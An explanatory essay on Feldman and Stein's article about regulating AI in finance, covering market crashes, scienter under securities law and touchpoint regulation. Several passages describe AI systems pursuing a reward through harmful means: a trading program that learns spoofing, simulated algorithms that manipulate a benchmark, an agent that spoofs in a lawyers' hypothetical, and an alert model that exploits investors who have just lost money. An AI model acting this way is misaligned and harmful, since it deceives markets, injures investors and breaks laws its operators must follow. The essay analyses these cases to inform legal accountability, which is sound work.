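# Robin Feldman and Kara Stein on Governing AI in the Financial Industry

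## The article, its authors and the market episodes it starts from

*AI Governance in the Financial Industry* is a 2022 article in volume 27 of the *Stanford Journal of Law, Business & Finance* by Robin Feldman, a law professor in San Francisco, and Kara Stein, a former commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Feldman and Stein argue that US law generally attaches a duty to either a person or an organisation, and that artificial intelligence is neither. They class it as a capacity that people and firms use, and propose to govern it through "touchpoint regulation", a framework built on touchpoints, types of evil and types of players. This account of their argument is based on the article's abstract, which also names four market episodes as signs of trouble to come: the Flash Crash, the Knight Capital incident, Twitter's "Hash Crash", and Robinhood.

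Feldman teaches at UC Law San Francisco, formerly UC Hastings. According to UC Law SF's *AI Law & Innovation Institute*, she and the school's Center for Innovation have advised government bodies on AI for almost a decade. Their work has included giving technical advice to congressional committees and taking part in a Federal Trade Commission hearing on algorithms and competition. Feldman had previously written an essay on trust in AI.

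Stein served on the SEC from 2013 to 2019. As she was leaving, she asked, "How do you regulate algorithms?" (Law360, *Artificial Intent*). She later directed an initiative on AI, data and capital markets at Feldman's school (UC Law SF, *Kara Stein*). In November 2021, shortly before the article's publication year, she joined the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Her term was due to end in October 2026, but the SEC announced her replacement on January 30, 2026 (CFO Brew, *SEC chair taps four new PCAOB members*, 2026), and she left in February (PCAOB, *Kara M. Stein*, official biography).

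### Trading programs, the SEC and scienter

Algorithmic trading is buying and selling by computer programs. Some programs follow fixed rules, such as selling a hundred shares every minute until none remain. Others learn from data, so their behaviour depends on the examples they have processed as well as the code a programmer wrote. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade at very high speed and usually hold what they buy only briefly. The difference between fixed rules and learning matters for the four episodes because readers of an article about AI might expect all of them to involve learning systems.

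The SEC dates from 1934. Gary Gensler, then its chair, told an audience at Yale Law School in February 2024 that the agency oversees capital markets worth $110 trillion and that its mission is to protect investors, help businesses raise capital, and keep markets fair, orderly and efficient. A separate agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.

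Much of the law that the SEC enforces depends on a person's state of mind. In his speech *AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law*, Gensler (2024) noted that a few parts of securities law impose strict liability, meaning responsibility without proof of intent or carelessness, for acts such as selling securities in an unregistered offering. Many of the main anti-fraud provisions require some form of intent or at least negligence. Lawyers call the guilty state of mind scienter. According to Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, regulators and private plaintiffs who allege market manipulation (misleading other traders about a security's price or the demand for it) must prove both intent and a manipulative act, and either may be hard to prove for certain kinds of AI. Feldman and Stein state more categorically that AI does not have intent, so it cannot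 form scienter.

### The Flash Crash, May 6, 2010

SEC and CFTC staff investigated this crash together and released their main findings on September 30, 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) includes these findings among several documents. Bad news about European government debt had made the market volatile all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m., according to the passages that TraderPlanet reprinted, a mutual fund company began a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The company wanted to hedge shares it already owned, since the sale would gain value if those shares fell.

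The company left the selling to an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun*. The company had made one sale of similar size in the preceding twelve months. That time, the program considered price and time as well as volume, people did some of the trading by hand, and the first 75,000 contracts took five hours to sell. On May 6, the company sold roughly 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes.

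High-frequency traders and other buyers absorbed the early sales. But trading volume was rising, and the program responded by sending more sell orders, CNNMoney (2010) reported. The rule used volume as a stand-in for liquidity, the availability of people willing to trade, but under stress volume can rise when liquidity doesn't. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute. The program then aims to sell about 900 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 20,000, the program aims to sell 1,800, even without any new buyers.

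During the flash crash, the price of E-Mini futures fell about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Arbitrageurs, who trade on price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Around 2:45 high-frequency firms were rapidly buying and reselling contracts to one another, which regulators likened to a game of hot potato. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from those of moments before, some at a penny or less and some at $100,000. The Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, and stocks briefly lost about $1 trillion in market value. The index recovered quickly and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

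How much blame the one program deserves is disputed. CME, the exchange that runs the E-Mini market, defended the sale in a statement reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010). It argued that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the orders were running, and that market sentiment had turned before the selling began. The first figure is a fair point about scale, but the second is weaker because the program's setting would have kept its share below a ceiling near 9% however violent the market became. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit", though he described the large algorithmic sale as the moment when the markets went into shock. His conclusion seems the safest reading, since the market was fragile, the program's rule was badly chosen, and other firms' programs spread the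 effects. Some of those firms may have used statistical models, but the selling program itself did arithmetic on a volume figure, and people had chosen to leave price out of the calculation.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied. The fault was in an order router, a program that takes a customer's "parent" order and sends smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it has filled the parent.

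The trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter in that code stopped it from sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 the firm installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

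On the morning of August 1, orders carrying the reused flag reached the eighth server and activated the old function. Without its counter, the function kept sending child orders for parent orders that other parts of Knight's system had already recorded as filled. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight unintentionally ended up holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

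People had several chances to stop this. From about 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had never linked that limit to anything that could halt trading. Then the technology team, working on the live system, removed the new code from the seven servers where it was running properly, which made the problem worse because the old code then ran on those servers too. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges (SEC 2013).

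The software carried out fixed instructions, though the wrong ones, and no learning system was involved. Investigators could trace the loss to a missed server and a change made seven years earlier.

### The Hash Crash, April 23, 2013

In the third episode, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as fast once the news agency and the White House denied the story.

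Many observers blamed programs that scan news and social media for alarming words and trade on them before a person could check. The speed makes that plausible, although people also read the tweet and sold, and other programs may have sold merely because prices were falling. How much each contributed is much less clear than the sequence of events at Knight. Of the three crashes, this one probably came closest to involving AI in today's sense, because firms do use learning systems to sort text into good and bad news, although a fixed list of keywords could do a crude version of this. Unlike in Knight's case, a news-reading program could have worked exactly as its designers intended and still have sold shares because of a false report.

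### Robinhood

Robinhood is a commission-free trading app that has drawn many first-time investors. The abstract mentions the company but gives no date or event, so it doesn't show what Feldman and Stein had in mind. At least two events before 2022 could fit, and they would be rather different examples.

One is a run of outages at Robinhood. *Why Robinhood Is Not a Fiduciary* lists platform failures on March 2, 3 and 9, 2020, which left customers unable to trade through it. That would be an infrastructure failure, closer to Knight than to AI. The other is the GameStop episode of January 2021. Shares in GameStop, a video game retailer, rose by nearly 1,000% in two weeks, according to TalksOnLaw's *Who's Liable After GameStop*. Users of the forum Reddit had noticed that many professional investors were betting on a fall, and their buying helped to produce a short squeeze, in which a rising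 price forces such investors to buy the shares back, driving the price higher still. On January 28 Robinhood temporarily stopped customers from buying certain securities. Robinhood's *Response to February 2, 2021 Letter re* (2021), a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, presents this as the firm's decision. People did the buying and a company restricted it, while software gave the buyers quick and free access to the market.

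A third possibility is that Feldman and Stein meant the design of the Robinhood app more than any one day's events. Kumar (2025), in *Silicon Valley Meets Vegas*, criticises Robinhood and similar platforms for combining AI with game-like features that may harm inexperienced investors. The app's design would suit an article about AI better than an outage would, but it fits less well with the abstract's word for its examples, "episodes".

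### Automation or AI?

One could object that these episodes show the dangers of automation and have little to do with AI. Gensler described AI as the use of math, data and computing power to find patterns and make predictions. The mutual fund's program hardly fits that description, since it only calculated 9% of a number, and Knight's router made no predictions. The Hash Crash may fit in part. Whether Robinhood fits depends on which event one picks.

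Some writers define AI more broadly. In *Artificial Financial Intelligence*, Magnuson (2020) counts high-frequency traders, quantitative hedge funds and automated advisers as instances of AI's impact on finance "to a greater or lesser degree". On that definition, the objection is partly about what the word means. The definition still matters because Feldman and Stein rest part of their case on AI's lack of intent. A 9% rule has no intent either, but one can infer fairly directly what the person who set it was trying to do. That inference is less direct when a system learns its own strategy, and none of the well-documented episodes tests it.

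Feldman and Stein could reply that they say only that each episode "foreshadows" conundrums and disruptions, and an episode can foreshadow AI's problems without involving AI. This works for some of what went wrong. Knight's staff could not diagnose a fault as quickly as the router could trade, and a learning system would be no slower. The Flash Crash spread because programs reacted to one another, and Gensler worried that AI could have a similar effect, with thousands of financial firms relying on a handful of underlying models and making similar decisions on the same signal. But the abstract also includes the claim, just before the examples, that AI has already reshaped financial markets, and a misfiring order router is poor evidence for that.

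Later events support Feldman and Stein's argument better than the market episodes do. In 2026 Robinhood launched Agentic Trading, a service that lets an AI agent read a news alert, spot an opportunity and place a trade in a customer's account, as LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes. The agent makes the kind of choice that people made in 2010, when staff at the mutual fund company decided what to sell and by which rule. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, calls agentic AI "qualitatively different from previous innovations". If Brunnermeier is right, Feldman and Stein were correct to expect something new, and the crashes of 2010 to 2013 are a limited guide to it.

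## Why rules aimed at people and firms fit AI poorly

Feldman and Stein argue that AI is neither a person nor an organisation and cannot form scienter. They add that rules that depend on a party's size or sophistication fit AI badly. They also argue that AI's activity is too diffuse, distributed and ephemeral for regulators to control by targeting the AI, or even the people and firms that securities law now targets. Finally, they say that some areas of law already depart from the usual approach of regulating through the entity or the individual, but without a unifying theory.

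The claim about intent carries much of the weight, and a trading example is the easiest way to test it.

### A program that learns to cancel its orders

Suppose a firm trains a trading program, rewards it for profit and gives it no other instruction. The program holds 10,000 shares priced at $20.00 and places orders to buy 50,000 more at slightly below that price. Other traders read the orders as a sign of demand and raise their bids. The program then sells its 10,000 shares at $20.05, making an extra $500, and cancels the buy orders. Because these steps raised its profit, training makes the program more likely to repeat them.

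Regulators call this spoofing when a person does it on purpose. The SEC's main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5 (eCFR, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, 1948), forbids "any person, directly or indirectly," to use a scheme to defraud, make a materially misleading statement or engage in a practice that operates as a deceit, in connection with buying or selling a security. The engineer who trained the program, the trader who switched it on and the firm can all break this rule, but the program cannot because it is not a person.

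Anyone who brings a case under Rule 10b-5 must prove scienter. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the plaintiffs accused an accounting firm of negligence and expressly disclaimed intentional misconduct. They lost because the U.S. Supreme Court read the rule as covering only intentional wrongdoing. The Court reasoned that an SEC rule cannot go further than the statute behind it, so the SEC could not rewrite Rule 10b-5 to cover careless users of AI. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Court imposed the same burden on the SEC's own civil suits under the rule. Federal appeals courts have generally accepted recklessness as enough. A private investor must also prove reliance and loss.

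In the example, the engineer asked the program for profit and knew nothing of the tactic. Unless they ignored an obvious danger, neither she nor the trader was dishonest or reckless. A company's state of mind ordinarily comes from its employees, so the firm probably lacks scienter too. But once somebody notices the pattern of cancelled orders and leaves the program running because it makes money, the SEC can point to a person who knew. The gap in the law is therefore widest for harm done before anyone notices, which gives firms an incentive not to look too closely.

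US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with using an automated program to spoof the E-Mini market, including on the day of the Flash Crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. Sarao had asked programmers for features that would keep his orders from being filled, and those requests were evidence of his intent. When a program learns to spoof by itself, prosecutors have no such requests to use as evidence.

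### Evidence from simulated markets

To study whether programs find such tactics, Rauterberg and his co-authors built a simulated stock market. In it, an algorithm traded shares and also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the average price of all trades weighted by their size. The other participants had their own reasons to trade, and some versions included a market maker, an intermediary that stands ready to buy and sell. The researchers trained algorithms with two methods of deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. One method chose from a fixed set of actions and the other from a continuous range. In both, the only reward was profit.

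Algorithms trained by each method learned to trade heavily and at a loss to move the benchmark, because they gained more on the contract than they lost on the shares. As an invented example, suppose the contract covers a million shares. Raising the benchmark by ten cents then earns $100,000, which more than covers $60,000 in trading losses. Rauterberg judges that a person who intentionally traded this way would plausibly have committed unlawful manipulation. The other traders, as a group, gained what the algorithm lost on its trades, so they had little reason to complain. The losses fell on third parties whose money depended on the benchmark.

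These results are good support for Feldman and Stein, and better than any of the market episodes they cite, because a harmful strategy appeared that no person had chosen. The results don't quite establish the spoofing example, though, because the algorithms moved prices by actually buying and selling, without using cancelled orders. The researchers also supplied the contract that made manipulation worthwhile. That is a fair design choice, since trillions of dollars of real contracts depend on benchmarks of this general kind, but it means the studies show that such manipulation is possible and provide little evidence of how often it happens.

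### From missing intent to missing liability

Peterson and Nolette (2025), both defence lawyers, apply the argument to criminal law in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*. They cite Feldman and Stein for the point that AI does not "have intent" and for the view that financial law is "entirely unprepared to address" some of the resulting issues. In one of Peterson and Nolette's hypotheticals, a small trading startup tells its AI agent to maximise returns and obey the securities laws. Unknown to the firm, the agent has learned from a version of the US Code that predates 2010, when Congress expressly outlawed spoofing. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it extensively.

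Peterson and Nolette argue that no human in the hypothetical acted "knowingly" or "willfully". The staff were negligent at worst, and due process generally prevents courts from imprisoning people for acts they neither directed nor knew about. The company is hard to convict too, since its criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. Courts could treat the agent as if it were a human employee, but they might then be unable to recover its reasons from the model. The anti-spoofing provision Peterson and Nolette cite belongs to commodities law, so it would apply if the startup traded futures rather than shares, but this error doesn't undermine their reasoning. Their conclusion is milder than Feldman and Stein's, because they expect agencies to fill part of the gap with civil statutes that require less proof of intent, and juries eventually to change their understanding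 of what it means to do something "knowingly" through an AI agent.

The claim that AI has no intent only weakly supports the conclusion that the law has little room for it. A corporation has no mind either, and courts have long found ways to attribute one to it. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that current programs lack intentions in the human sense and that a program is never the responsible party, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that courts should presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people who design, maintain and use a program should also have to show reasonable care, even where a human defendant would be liable only for recklessness, knowledge or purpose.

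Ayres and Balkin argue that the law considers a defendant's state of mind largely to protect liberty. If speakers were liable for every false statement about a public figure, for example, many would also withhold true ones. A program has no liberty to protect, and the threat of liability won't deter it from speaking. Ayres and Balkin add that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Under their approach, the outcome of the spoofing case would depend on whether the firm tested the program for this behaviour and monitored cancellations.

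That is attractive, but the point about liberty is less convincing in trading than in speech. The firms that run the programs can still fear liability, and they cancel orders all day for innocent reasons, usually because the price has moved. Spoofing differs from an ordinary cancellation because the trader already intends to cancel when placing the order. If the law drops intent, it needs some other way to tell the two apart. One possibility is to run the program in a simulated market and see whether it places large buy orders mainly when it has shares to sell. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a more general set of factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the AI a legal person. Courts might be able to adopt this approach themselves. After *Hochfelder*, however, only Congress could introduce a negligence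 standard under Rule 10b-5, and the FAIRR bill proposed a change along those lines.

### Duties that need no intent

Feldman and Stein write that "many" securities law contexts require scienter. A few exceptions do not refute that claim, but the exceptions are fairly large.

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue over a false statement in a registration statement, the document a company files before offering securities to the public. The company is liable even for an innocent error. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, which makes their liability resemble negligence. If an AI tool invents a revenue figure and the company includes it in a registration statement, investors can sue the company without proving intent. Section 11 doesn't cover the spoofing program because no registration statement is involved.

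*Aaron* comes closer, because the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC need not prove scienter under sections 17(a)(2) and 17(a)(3) of the 1933 Act. Section 17(a)(3) covers practices that operate as a deceit on a purchaser. Whoever bought the program's shares at $20.05 was a purchaser, so the SEC could argue that the firm had been negligent. But if the program had used false sell orders to buy shares at a low price, its victims would have been sellers, whom the provision does not protect. Private investors generally cannot sue under section 17(a), so the gap is narrower for the SEC than for the people who lost money.

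The SEC's case against Knight Capital is the clearest counterexample. It was the agency's first enforcement action under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule it adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC's order, the rule requires brokers and dealers with market access to keep controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. Those controls must block erroneous orders and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, and the chief executive must certify every year that they comply. Knight's controls failed for both kinds of order, and its chief executive had signed a certificate that referred only to having "processes."

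Nobody at Knight intended the trades, but the violation didn't require intent. The SEC's order describes the violation as willful, which a footnote defines as meaning only that "the person charged with the duty knows what he is doing". He need not know he is breaking a rule. The SEC also found that the router had accidentally broken another rule by sending short sales (sales of shares Knight did not own) without marking them as such. In 2021, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, similarly imposed penalties of about $70 million on Robinhood, partly for poor supervision of the technology behind its March 2020 outages.

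So a duty placed on a firm can work well when software causes the harm, at least when the software malfunctions. The duty is harder to apply to a strategy the software has learned. The spoofing program's orders may be small enough to pass every capital limit, and because they make money, they are not errors when measured against the program's objective or, in a sense, the firm's. Rule 15c3-5 also requires controls reasonably designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements, which looks broad enough to cover these orders. But if cancelling them breaks a rule only when somebody intended it, a firm could say that its controls had let nothing unlawful through. The SEC could reply that a reasonable broker guards against the tactic anyway, and none of the episodes settled that question.

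Credit discrimination law offers a contrast, though Feldman and Stein's abstract does not mention lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to know why they were refused, whether a person or a machine made the decision. This avoids the problem of intent but raises another problem, as Fletcher and Le (2022) explain in *The Future of AI Accountability in the Financial Markets*. The lending company Upstart uses models with 1,500 variables, and although its system generates rejection notices automatically, a model of that general type may have no single reason for a refusal that a human could understand. Lending law has also allowed disparate impact claims, which challenge neutral practices that harm a protected group and require no proof of intent to discriminate, but the federal government has been retreating from them. An executive order in April 2025 directed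 agencies to give these claims low priority, and that November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing them from the regulation that implements the Act.

### Size, sophistication and scattered activity

The abstract gives no example of a rule that fails because it depends on size or sophistication, but banking and securities law offer possible ones. Banking rules grow stricter as a bank gets larger, and securities law lets wealthy or expert investors buy riskier products on the theory that they can look after themselves. AI does seem to make size and sophistication less reliable grounds for deciding which rules should apply. Sarao was one man with modified software, yet prosecutors linked his large orders to a market crash. An inexperienced investor with an AI agent may have access to expert analysis but be unable to tell when it is wrong, so it is unclear whether to treat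 that investor as sophisticated. The criticism doesn't apply to every financial rule, however, since regulators have already written some that don't depend on size, such as Rule 15c3-5, which covers all brokers and dealers with market access.

The claim that AI's activity is too scattered to control through the parties now regulated is harder to assess. Fletcher and Le, writing in the same year, similarly find that AI fits poorly into existing categories, and that regulators had published guidance without demanding source code or setting specific standards for developers. But they insist that AI can no more be accountable than a computer or a telephone can, and that accountability must rest with developers and the firms that deploy AI.

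The phrase "currently targeted" in Feldman and Stein's abstract can be read in two ways. It may mean that the law targets too few of the companies involved. One company may build a model, a second adapt it for trading, a third run it and a fourth provide the connection to the exchange. Securities regulation reaches the broker at the end of that chain directly and the model's builder perhaps not at all. This complaint is persuasive, but extending the law to the other companies would leave the entity pathway intact. The phrase may also mean that no list of people and firms would be adequate, but the evidence for that is much thinner. Even an order that lasts a fraction of a second leaves a record, and investigators reconstructed Knight's 45-minute trading failure in great detail.

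### Technology-neutral rules and the missing theory

Recent SEC leaders have not accepted that AI needs its own rules. DLA Piper's *SEC Roundtable Presents Both Risks and Opportunities of AI* (2025) describes a March 2025 event where Mark Uyeda, then acting chairman, called for a "technology-neutral approach". Panellists agreed that existing rules could largely handle AI, since fraud and manipulation are old problems. They also warned that AI agents obscure the human decisions behind a trade and make it harder to hold anyone responsible. Feldman and Stein had made a similar argument.

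Paul Atkins, a later SEC chairman, took the same line in March 2026, saying in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* that "misconduct remains misconduct, regardless of the medium." In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, also that spring, he said it was wrong to think that AI requires an entirely new regulatory regime. Firms, he said, "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy."

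That last sentence could serve as the unifying theory that Feldman and Stein find missing. It would explain the Knight order and section 11 reasonably well, but not Rule 10b-5, which requires somebody to have had a guilty mind. Saying that misconduct remains misconduct does not settle whether cancelled orders that nobody planned are misconduct. A chairman's speeches also do not bind courts, and Atkins noted that he spoke only for himself.

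Atkins was also less attached to the existing categories when he discussed blockchain software. He observed that a single automated system can execute a trade, manage collateral and settle the transaction within seconds, while the law divides regulated functions among brokers or dealers, exchanges, clearing agencies and transfer agents. He suggested new rules and exemptions to address this mismatch. Feldman and Stein make much the same complaint about AI, and it is not obvious why software that crosses legal categories should justify new rules for blockchain but neutrality for AI.

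## Treating AI as a capacity: touchpoint regulation

Feldman and Stein respond to the lack of a unifying theory by treating AI as something that people and organisations can do. They call it "an activity or a capacity" that mediates relations between individuals and entities. They also call it a "superpower" that opens new avenues for "mere mortals", as flight does for superheroes.

Feldman and Stein move from the flight image to touchpoint regulation. They describe its three parts (touchpoints, types of evil and types of players) as scaffolding that any law of AI in finance will need, though they present the article as only a beginning. The abstract doesn't define these parts or list any categories within them. A touchpoint is ordinarily a place where two things meet, so a natural reading is that a rule would apply where AI meets a customer or a market, and that its content would depend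 on the possible harm and who was involved.

### What the flight comparison explains

A high fence keeps strangers off a landowner's property because people can't fly. If some people gained the power of flight, trespass would still be illegal, but the fence would no longer do much to prevent it. Lawmakers would probably write rules about where flyers may cross and land. They would apply those rules both to a lone flyer and to a company that employed a hundred, and nobody would treat flight itself as having intentions.

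The comparison makes AI's lack of intent less puzzling, because only the users of a capacity have intentions. It also draws attention to limits on financial activity that lawmakers may have taken for granted. A trader working by hand can place only so many orders in a day, and a broker can telephone only so many customers. A rule that worked tolerably well within those limits may work badly when AI removes them.

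The superhero comparison is weaker when a system acts without step-by-step direction. A superhero chooses where to fly, but a customer who uses Robinhood's trading agent may choose only a goal and leave the agent to pick the trades. That is more like telling a hired pilot where to go. If the pilot broke the law on the way, a court would want to know what the pilot knew, which brings back the problem of intent. Feldman and Stein also write of "the actions of artificial intelligence", which is in tension with treating AI as a capacity, since capacities don't act. Ayres and Balkin's description of AI programs as risky agents better suits systems like the trading agent.

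A superhero's power of flight also belongs to the superhero, whereas a broker may rent its AI from a company that supplies the same model to competitors, which makes it unclear whose capacity the model is. These difficulties are problems with the superhero analogy more than with the proposal, because a rule about what happens when an order reaches an exchange could work whether the AI is more like a power the broker uses or an agent that makes its own decisions.

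### Programmable, predictable and unpredictable harm

In a speech at Yale, which appears in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Chair Speaks on AI, Finance, Movies, and the Law* (2024), Gensler said that Stein and her co-author distinguished programmable, predictable and unpredictable harm. The abstract does not mention this distinction. Gensler did not call these harms the "types of evil", so treating the two lists as the same would be a guess.

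Gensler explained that programmable harm, in which someone optimises an algorithm to manipulate the market or defraud the public, is simply fraud. With predictable harm, the issue is whether the person who deployed a model knowingly or recklessly disregarded foreseeable risks, or failed to act reasonably. Gensler asked whether a firm had built guardrails around existing prohibitions, such as the one on trading ahead of a customer's order, and whether it had tested the model before deployment and kept monitoring it afterwards. He had no settled answer for truly unpredictable harm and expected the courts to work out part of it. He thought most opportunities for deception at the time fell into the first two categories. He used the three categories again in October 2024, according to Charltons Quantum's *Gary Gensler, US SEC Chair Discusses AI, Fraud, and Investor Protection*.

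This classification is closer to existing law than the talk of superpowers might suggest. Programmable harm corresponds roughly to intent, and predictable harm to recklessness or negligence. Only the third category clearly needs new law. The categories also depend on what some person could have known, so applying them still requires looking at people.

As knowledge grows, more harms become predictable. In simulated-market experiments, profit-seeking algorithms learned to manipulate a benchmark, so it is now harder for a firm to claim that it couldn't have foreseen such behaviour. Gensler went further, arguing that anyone who deploys a self-learning system does so knowingly and must put guardrails on it. That is a sensible general duty, but a firm can know that a program will change without knowing which changes to test for.

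### An illustration: a brokerage app that prompts trades

In a hypothetical example that is not from Feldman and Stein, a broker has a million customers and earns 50 cents on each trade. It licenses a model from a software company to decide when to send notifications, and it rewards the model for trades. The model learns that customers who have just lost money trade more if they receive an evening alert about a share that has risen. Every alert is accurate, and average trading rises from four trades a month per customer to six. The broker earns an extra $1 million a month, while customers lose an average of $2 on each extra trade, or $4 million a month in total.

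This case has at least three touchpoints: the broker chooses the reward, the alert reaches the customer, and the customer's order reaches the market. The main evil at the first two is a conflict of interest, because the model serves the broker's revenue at the customers' expense. At the third it may be herding, if the same alert sends 100,000 people to buy the same share. The players are the software company, the broker and the customers. The broker is the obvious player to do the checking for a conflict, because it picked the reward and can see both its own revenue and its customers' results. It could, for example, send no alerts to 10,000 customers and compare their returns with everyone else's.

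By contrast, under current law, an SEC rule called Regulation Best Interest bars brokers from placing their interests ahead of retail customers' when they make a recommendation. A broker could argue that an accurate price alert isn't a recommendation. A rule tied to the touchpoint could cover any prompt to trade, whether or not it counts as a recommendation. The three parts are a useful checklist for drafting such a rule, but the drafter would still have to specify how large a conflict the law tolerates and what an investor or the SEC must prove.

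### Three more specific proposals

Other proposals do supply one. In July 2023, the SEC proposed rules on predictive data analytics, which Hemmerich and Vogt outline in *Artificial Intelligence in the Securities Industry* (2024). In December 2023, U.S. Senators Mark Warner and John Kennedy introduced the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (FAIRR). In April 2026, Choudhuri, a graduate law student at New York University, argued in a post titled *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* for audits at "key market touchpoints" and a sliding scale of liability. The post does not mention Feldman and Stein, and the shared word "touchpoint" may be a coincidence.

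| Proposal | Whom it binds | When it applies | What the SEC or an investor must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRR bill, 2023 | Anyone who directly or indirectly deploys an AI model or causes its deployment | After the model's conduct breaches securities law | The breach, but no intent or negligence; reasonable preventive steps are a defence |
| SEC proposal, 2023 | Brokers, dealers and investment advisers that must register with the SEC | When a firm uses the technology in its dealings with investors | That the firm failed to deal with a conflict of interest or to keep the necessary policies and records |
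| Choudhuri, 2026 | Firms at market touchpoints, and companies and advisers that use AI in disclosures | Before harm, through audits, and afterwards, through liability | Anything from the breach alone to scienter, depending on the use |

Under the FAIRR bill, nobody would have to prove intent or carelessness, but a deployer could escape liability by taking reasonable steps, such as enforcing written policies designed to prevent violations. Gensler was therefore only partly right to describe the bill as "essentially" imposing strict liability. It is closer to negligence, apparently with the burden of proof on the deployer.

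The bill would fill the gap in Rule 10b-5 for the program that learns to cancel its orders, but it might cover too much. If the law presumes guilty intent for everything a model does, even a firm whose model cancels orders because the price has moved would need to defend itself by showing that it took reasonable steps. The bill might achieve nothing for the brokerage app, because it presumes a state of mind but still requires someone to identify an unlawful act, and sending accurate alerts may not be one.

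The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects to the bill on economic grounds. Its *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* argues that liability should fall on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. A brokerage with a compliance department can usually manage securities risks more cheaply than the company that built a general-purpose model, though the builder may be a tempting target for lawsuits because it is prominent and can pay. Cato concedes that having one clearly liable party would save administrative costs, but expects the damage to incentives to outweigh the saving. It also objects that presuming intent would circumvent requirements the Supreme Court has read into the law.

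This objection holds for model builders, but the bill is aimed at deployers. In the example, the broker deploys the model, so the broker would be liable under the Cato Institute's own reasoning. The bill mentions developers separately, in a clause that would prevent them from contracting out of liability for design defects. The problem is the phrase "causes to be deployed", which is loose enough that a court might apply it to a builder. Narrower wording would meet much of the objection.

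The bill stalled after a committee hearing in January 2024, the last action listed in LegiScan's *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2023). On August 6, 2026, Warner and Kennedy introduced a new version, the *Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act* (2026), which appears to take a different approach. According to PRIA's *FAIRR Act*, a summary from a bill-tracking service, the SEC would have 180 days to write rules requiring brokers, dealers and companies that issue securities, among others, to test and monitor their AI and keep it under human oversight. The summary's only point about liability is that using AI would not let firms break or avoid securities laws. If that is the whole provision, the new bill would do much less than the old one to address missing intent.

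The SEC's 2023 proposal fits the brokerage app best. It would have required firms to identify conflicts of interest in their use of "covered technology" and eliminate or neutralise them. Gensler illustrated the concern in his speech by recalling that his mother dressed him in green and his twin brother in red, so he might respond less well to green prompts. A platform that discovered this could avoid green for his benefit or for its own. The proposal would have applied to the second case even without proof that anyone meant to exploit him. It would not have applied to the spoofing program, which interacts with the market rather than with customers.

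The proposal defined covered technology broadly, to include any algorithm, model or "similar method or process" that predicts or guides investment-related behaviour or outcomes. This avoids arguments over whether a fixed rule counts as AI, but on a plain reading the definition might include a spreadsheet that ranks funds. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with others from the previous administration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2026). As of November 2026, the agency had issued no regulations specifically about AI. It had received petitions to make companies disclose how they govern AI, but had not indicated whether it would act on them.

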